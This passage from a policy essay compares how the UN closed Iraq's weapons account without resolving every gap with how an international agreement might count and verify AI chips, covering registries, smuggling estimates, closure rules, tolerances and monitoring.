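On his last day at the UN, Perricos told the members that inspectors could have clarified some of the open issues with more samples, interviews and documents, but others would have stayed open even then. He said that "under the present circumstances" the remaining issues "cannot be resolved", and left the Council to decide whether to accept the uncertainty.

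The Council adopted resolution 1762 by 14 votes to none, with Russia abstaining. Its members gave quite different accounts of what they were doing:

- Khalilzad said there was no longer any reason to believe that significant quantities of Saddam-era weapons remained undiscovered.
- Britain's ambassador, Emyr Jones Parry, said: "We are not closing the file on weapons of mass destruction in Iraq." Britain was only changing its approach, by relying on Iraq to join and observe international treaties.
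- France said that a low level of uncertainty remained but no longer justified exceptional monitoring of a sovereign, elected government.
- South Africa voted in favour but would have preferred to end the mandate on the basis of a UN report. Indonesia had wanted a technical assessment of the open issues first.
- Russia objected that UNMOVIC had not certified that the file could close, and that the resolution gave no clear answer about what weapons Iraq had in March 2003.

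France gave the clearest justification, because it admitted the uncertainty and explained why the Council could accept it. The change of government was a good reason to worry less about a secret weapons programme, but it was not evidence of where the missing shells were. Lost shells might also be more dangerous in a country with an active insurgency.

Russia had argued for years that inspectors' unanswered questions should not delay the end of sanctions, while the United States and Britain had insisted on answers. By 2007 the two sides had switched positions. Russia said it had repeatedly asked the sponsors to submit the relevant parts of the Iraq Survey Group's report to the Council, but that they had preferred not to. An American diplomatic cable published by Scoop describes the briefings that day as a way to end UNMOVIC without a written "final report". Such a report would probably have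 had to list the unresolved issues.

### The end of the restrictions in 2010

Resolution 1762 ended the inspections but left Iraq's disarmament obligations in force. Iraq joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2009, which made its remaining chemical weapons subject to inspection under that treaty. On 15 December 2010 the Council adopted resolution 1957, which ended the weapons measures in paragraphs 8 to 13 of resolution 687.

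The Council was originally to lift the oil embargo once it found that Iraq had completed everything in those paragraphs. It never made that finding, but it lifted the embargo in May 2003, two months after the invasion. It ended the weapons measures seven years later because it was satisfied with the new government's commitments.

No UN body declared the issues on the March 2003 list resolved. The Iraq Survey Group partly explained some of them, and individual governments said Iraq no longer had the weapons, but nobody produced a final balance for the mustard shells, bombs or anthrax.

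## Setting a settled point for a balance of AI chips

Several research groups have proposed international agreements that would limit AI development by controlling the advanced chips it depends on. Inspectors would compare the number of chips made with the number they could find, much as UNSCOM compared Iraq's imports and production with what was left. Some chips would always be missing, and governments would have to decide how many missing chips they could accept.

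The main studies that mention Iraq do not use it to work out when a chip account should be closed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the air strikes of December 1998 as a precedent for using force to stop a dangerous programme. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) cites Saddam Hussein's fear that inspectors would expose his security services as an example of the conflict between openness and secrecy. Any lesson from Iraq about closing a chip account is therefore an inference.

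### Why an agreement might count chips

Developers train the most advanced AI models on thousands of specialised chips, each costing tens of thousands of dollars. Harack and colleagues, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, consider hardware easier to control than data or algorithms because it is physical. A known total limits what a state can hide. If a state has a million chips and inspectors can see that 950,000 are being used for permitted work, at most 50,000 can be used for anything else. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning fails if the state is making more chips in secret.

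The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it is safe to do so. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Nobody can check that limit on computers they do not know about, so states would have to declare every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Researchers measure the power of other chips in "H100-equivalents". Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level, and 1,000 would need about 12 days.

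In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues at RAND (2025) write that inspectors have to check both that the declared uses of chips follow the rules and that there are no large undeclared uses. A chip count mainly helps with the second check. RAND's scope is less demanding than MIRI's because it covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

Even a perfect count of chips would not show what they were doing or who was using them, because companies rent out computing power remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes twice-yearly reports on how many operations each cloud customer has used. Providers would calculate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed in use and the running time.

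### Declarations, registries and inspections

Proposals for chip accounting have become more specific since 2023. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) described a duty to report the location and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, to verify that "not many" such chips were in use at undeclared locations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) added inspections of chip factories to establish how many chips they made.

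Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), want firms to document every transfer along the supply chain. They also suggest that inspectors count the chips in data centres and install cameras to ensure the chips stay there. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a global registry of production volumes and sales. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) would track each chip from fabrication to destruction, and compares this to nuclear material accounting.

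MIRI's draft treaty has some of the most detailed rules:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| First register | Within 120 days, with the location, type and quantity of chips, and serial numbers where available |
| Updates | At least every 90 days |
| Transfers | 14 days' notice, and approval by the treaty's technical body |
| New chips | Tracked from the factory to a declared facility |
| Broken or surplus chips | Treated as working until the technical body certifies their destruction |
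| Suspected sites | Access within 24 hours of an approved request, up to 20 times a year in each country |

The rule on broken chips would prevent a repeat of Iraq's unilateral destruction, because a state could not claim credit for chips it destroyed without witnesses. But the rule would apply only once the treaty is in force. A company that scrapped its old servers two years before then would have no certificate and might not have the servers' serial numbers.

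The deadline for the first register is also hard to reconcile with the timeline in the draft's appendix, under which authorities would find groups of more than 100 H100-equivalents by day 100, but groups of 16 only in the second year. An honest government could therefore miss some chips in its first declaration. It would need a way to correct the register without admitting a violation, which Iraq lacked under the stricter reading of resolution 1441.

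Another gap arises because owners do not have to register groups of up to 16 chips. In theory, 50,000 missing H100s could be held legally in 3,125 groups of 16. Scher and colleagues do not expect many chips to be held this way, but an inspector would need an estimate of the number before treating a difference between production and the register as suspicious.

The proposals are less specific about how many chips may remain unaccounted for. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) comes close to a closure criterion. It suggests a census of existing chips based on manufacturers' records, which could probably reduce the unaccounted-for computing power to a level comparable with other minor sources, such as consumer chips. This benchmark still needs a number, but it is sensible, since there is little point in hunting for the last few thousand chips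 if anyone can buy as much computing power in gaming computers.

Harack and colleagues ask how worried a government should be if it could perfectly verify 80 per cent of another state's hardware and none of the rest. They answer that this depends on the political reasons for the agreement, which is close to the Amorim panel's view that how much uncertainty to accept is a policy judgement. Harack and colleagues also note that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable.

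### How well anyone can count chips today

The best public totals are estimates. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the research group Epoch AI put the world's AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Epoch AI worked mainly from financial reports and analysts' estimates, because manufacturers often do not publish exact sales.

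Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* shows how rough such estimates can be. Epoch AI infers the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from two data centres that hold an estimated 1.3 million of them, "perhaps about 50%" of all those deployed. That gives a total of 2.6 million, but the total would be 3.25 million if the true share were 40 per cent, and about 2.2 million if it were 60 per cent. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on estimates by outside analysts.

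The totals also grow quickly. According to Epoch AI's dataset *AI chips*, updated in November 2026, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s. A 1 per cent error in Broadcom's total for that quarter would be 20,000 H100-equivalents.

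Resale makes it harder to establish where chips are. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 despite American export controls, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities and journalists detect. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone.

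One company's chip account already has a large unexplained residual. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. The gap of about 50,000, or 37 per cent of the imports, does not prove smuggling. The missing chips might be in a warehouse or at a site that Nvidia did not visit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

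### How chips differ from Iraq's weapons

Iraq was supposed to have no banned weapons left, so most entries in its accounts concerned things it had fired or destroyed. Under most chip proposals, states could keep and use their declared chips, and inspectors could recount them whenever they doubted the last result. Using a chip does not consume it, so a chip account would have no equivalent of the 19,500 bombs Iraq said it had dropped on Iran.

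The starting total should also be easier to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* counts fewer than two dozen facilities that could make advanced chips in 2023. Scher and colleagues write that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and that two or three companies supply most of the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could compare memory sales with declared chip production, as UNSCOM used parachute tail sections to check the number of R-400 bombs. China's growing domestic industry is the main exception, because outsiders would depend more on the Chinese government's figures until inspectors could enter the factories.

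Most manufacturers already give their chips serial numbers, according to *OHGOOD*, a proposal for an international body to coordinate such controls. The proposal recommends identifiers that nobody can remove without disabling the chip or leaving visible damage. Serial numbers helped UNSCOM close the account of imported missiles, while for the mustard account it had to rely on weights and rounded totals.

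Unlike a shell in a bunker, hidden chips also need electricity to work. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 20,000 of them would need 14 megawatts, not counting cooling. But chips, unlike mustard shells, can be owned for legitimate reasons, and they change hands easily in a huge legal market.

### An invented example

Suppose that the parties to an agreement start with the following balance. All the figures are invented.

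| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Produced, known to within 1 per cent | 10,000,000 |
| Counted by inspectors | −9,450,000 |
| Declared retired, with physical evidence | −300,000 |
| Declared retired, on paper only | −200,000 |
| Residual | 50,000 |

Inspectors have seen 97.5 per cent of the chips or found their remains, a far better result than in any of Iraq's chemical accounts. But suppose the parties have also agreed that 20,000 missing chips would be cause for concern. The 50,000 chips still unaccounted for are two and a half times that number.

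The inspectors cannot tell whether those 50,000 chips exist. A 1 per cent error in the production figure is 100,000 chips, five times the level of concern. The true number missing could be as high as 150,000, or it could be zero if production was 50,000 lower than the inspectors thought. Even if they found all 50,000 chips and the balance closed, another 100,000 could still be missing.

The result depends even more on how the inspectors treat the retirements that only paper records support.

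| Rule for retired chips | Open quantity | Range, given the production error |
|---|---|---|
| Accept all declared retirements | 50,000 | −50,000 to 150,000 |
| Accept only those with physical evidence | 250,000 | 150,000 to 350,000 |

The stricter rule makes the open quantity five times as large, although no chip has moved. Iraq's open quantity grew in a similar way when UNMOVIC stopped accepting that a fire had destroyed 438 mustard bombs.

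To bring the error in the production estimate below 20,000 chips, the parties would have to know production to within 0.2 per cent. They could do this by replacing the estimate with a list of serial numbers from the factories, but not by searching more. Inspectors would then know exactly which listed chips were missing, and would be uncertain only about chips that a factory had never listed. They would look for those by checking purchases of memory and other inputs, not by searching data centres.

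### What a closure rule has to settle

The example works only if somebody has chosen the level of concern and decided what counts as proof. The table sets out one possible rule, based on what went wrong in Iraq.

| Choice | One possible rule |
|---|---|
| Significant quantity | The computing power needed to break the training limit within a year |
| Evidence for retired chips | Full credit for witnessed destruction or identifiable remains; credit for paper records after a random check |
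| Cut-off date | Proof for each chip made after a fixed date; a estimate for older chips |
| Age | A discount for chips that have probably failed, but not for chips that are merely slow |
| Reopening a closed entry | Only if new evidence contradicts it |
| Decision | Inspectors close an account that passes; governments have a limited time to object |
| Monitoring | More searches while a gap remains, and fewer as it shrinks |

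#### A significant quantity in computing power

A count of chips is a poor measure because chips differ so much in computing power. By Epoch AI's figures, an older Nvidia A100 equals about a third of an H100, while a newer B200 equals about two and a half. The 50,000 missing chips in the example would amount to about 16,000 H100-equivalents if they were all A100s, and about 126,000 if they were all B200s. With a threshold of 20,000 H100-equivalents, the A100s would pass and the B200s would fail by a wide margin.

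For chips, the equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity would be the computing power needed for one banned training run. The next table uses MIRI's assumptions about how fast an H100 works.

| Limit on a training run (operations) | H100-equivalents needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (MIRI's draft) | 32 |
| 10²⁵ | 320 |
| 10²⁶ | 3,200 |
| 10²⁷ | 32,000 |

A level of concern of 20,000 H100-equivalents would therefore suit a limit of about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. It would be far too high for MIRI's draft, since 20,000 H100s could reach the draft's much lower limit in about 14 hours. Parties that adopted such a low limit would need to find almost every group of chips, and no plausible balance of 10 million chips could close to within 32. They would have to rely mainly on searches and informants, or accept a higher limit.

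#### Evidence for retired chips

A chip agreement could grade evidence as UNSCOM did, but define the grades in advance and specify how much credit each earns.

Paper records can be useful if inspectors can check them against physical remains. If the remains of the 200,000 chips retired in the example were in scrapyards or storage, inspectors could pick 300 entries at random and ask to see the chips. If they found all 300, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the entries, or fewer than 2,000 chips, were false. This works only if the inspectors choose the entries and the remains survive. If a recycler had shredded the chips and sold the metal, the state would have the same problem that Iraq had with its melted missile engines.

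The inspectors would also have to identify what they were shown. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, an account of recent prosecutions, suspects in a $2.5 billion case allegedly used fake documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. Counting server cases would not have exposed the dummy equipment. Inspectors would need to read the serial numbers electronically and switch on a random sample of machines.

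Scher and colleagues write that AI chips typically last only a few years, but a closure rule needs an annual failure rate for each model. With 10 million chips in use, raising the assumed rate from 2 to 3 per cent would make another 100,000 retirements a year look normal. Manufacturers and large cloud companies could supply repair records before an agreement starts. Without these records, a state could hide working chips by declaring them failed, and an honest state with unreliable chips might look guilty.

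#### A cut-off date for old stock

Much of Iraq's account of its chemical weapons depended on how many its army had fired in the 1980s, before anyone required it to keep records for inspectors. A chip agreement could avoid some of this problem by requiring full proof only for chips made after a certain date. For older chips, the parties would agree on an estimate of the number missing and stop asking about individual chips unless new evidence appeared.

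Rapid growth makes this easier. If sales of computing power keep growing 2.5 times a year, the latest year's chips will account for about 60 per cent of the total ever sold, and chips more than three years old for about 6 per cent. But Scher and colleagues warn that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China would still be there no matter how many new chips other countries bought.

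A date in the future would also encourage states to buy and hide chips before it arrived. Governments could avoid this by choosing a date before negotiations began, if manufacturers' records from that date on were good enough.

#### Discounting for age

Chips eventually fail, much as Iraq's sarin decayed, so a rule could lower the count of missing chips each year by a measured failure rate. The rate would have to come from both stored chips and chips in use, since a hidden chip might spend years switched off.

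The case for discounting old chips just because newer ones are faster is weaker. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve. Suppose a fifth of the working chips among the missing 50,000 fail each year. After three years, 25,600 would still work, but with algorithms 27 times more efficient, they could do as much training as about 690,000 chips could have done at the start. MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by restricting research on algorithms. If such research continued, the level of concern would have to be lowered over time, even as the missing chips aged.

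#### Reopening a closed entry

A chip agreement could prevent disputes like the one over Iraq's 14 target missiles by listing the events that reopen a settled entry. These might include the serial number of a chip recorded as destroyed turning up in a working machine, a forged certificate, or factory records showing more production than the state declared.

The inspectors might also reopen related entries. If one certificate from a recycling company proved false, it would be reasonable to check all the company's other certificates, but not to reopen the whole national account. The parties would have to agree on such limits before the first dispute, while neither side knew which one the limits would favor.

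#### Who decides

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China, the initial members of the executive council, must both agree to every major decision. Each could therefore keep the other's account open indefinitely, as any permanent member of the Security Council could do to Iraq. Inspections of suspected sites also need both countries' agreement, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all of the technical body's information and letting each run its own verification.

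A better default would be for the technical body to close any account that met the agreed test. A government could object within, say, 60 days, but it would have to identify the entry it doubted and give its evidence to the inspectors. This rule would have prevented the United States or Britain from treating Iraq as having failed merely because the Council could not agree. However, a government with good intelligence might be unable to object without exposing a source.

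### What monitoring can offset

The Amorim panel proposed reinforced monitoring as a remedy for gaps in an account, and this could work better for chips than for filled shells. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure power use and similar signals, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer, if complete, could verify compliance by itself, although engineers have yet to build or test many of the technologies.

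For missing chips, the last three would probably matter most, because inspectors cannot attach a sensor to a machine they have not found. Inspectors could also look for buildings with unusual power demand. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about centres of 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

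Whether monitoring can offset 50,000 missing chips depends partly on how widely their owner can spread them out. They would be conspicuous if they were all running in one building. Splitting them among 500 buildings, with 100 chips in each, might hide them but would make it harder to train one large model. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to train across that many sites with little loss of efficiency. If that assumption holds, a closure rule should give less credit for satellite images and more for measures that work against small sites, such as tracking sales and protecting informants.

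Monitoring can offset a large gap only if the activity it is meant to prevent takes months. If the 50,000 chips were H100s, they would need about 234 days to carry out 10²⁷ operations. Inspectors with a 10 per cent chance of noticing the project each month would have a 56 per cent chance of catching it before it finished. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, the same chips would reach it in less than six hours, and inspectors would almost certainly be too late.

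### Objections to a fixed tolerance

A government could exploit any published tolerance. If the limit were 20,000 missing chips, the government could hide 19,000 and still pass. If the count restarted each year, it could hide 95,000 in five years, and ten governments doing the same could hide 950,000. The tolerance should therefore apply to a running total, and the parties should set it well below a dangerous quantity in case several states pool their hidden chips.

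Cheating close to the limit would also be risky. A state that hid 19,000 chips would fail if honest mistakes elsewhere in its account added 1,001 more. It could invent retirements to compensate, as Iraq invented six destroyed missiles to make its totals balance, but each false entry would give inspectors another chance to catch it. Keeping the limit secret would make cheating harder still, but then the state would not know when it had done enough, which was one of the main problems in Iraq.

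Without a set tolerance, officials would still have to decide when to stop asking questions. The phrase "not many" in the 2023 proposal is also a tolerance, and a government could exploit its vagueness by reading it too strictly or too loosely.

The opposite objection is that an honest state might be unable to meet a strict rule. In the example, cooperation could not recover chips that a bankrupt company had shredded before the agreement. A government may also not know what its citizens own. Epoch AI notes that selling smuggled chips is not illegal within China, but buyers and their foreign suppliers would still have reason to keep quiet if a declaration exposed them to American sanctions or prosecution. The Iraqi scientists who dumped anthrax near a palace stayed silent for a similar reason.

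MIRI's draft includes compensation for owners who hand over their chips, and an amnesty for past smuggling would make that offer more useful. The United States would have to let some people who broke its export laws go unpunished, but in return inspectors could learn where hundreds of thousands of chips were. If an honest state still could not explain its gap, the rule could allow a provisional closure, followed by extra inspections for a fixed period and then a final decision. Governments would have to agree in advance to close the account if those inspections found nothing.
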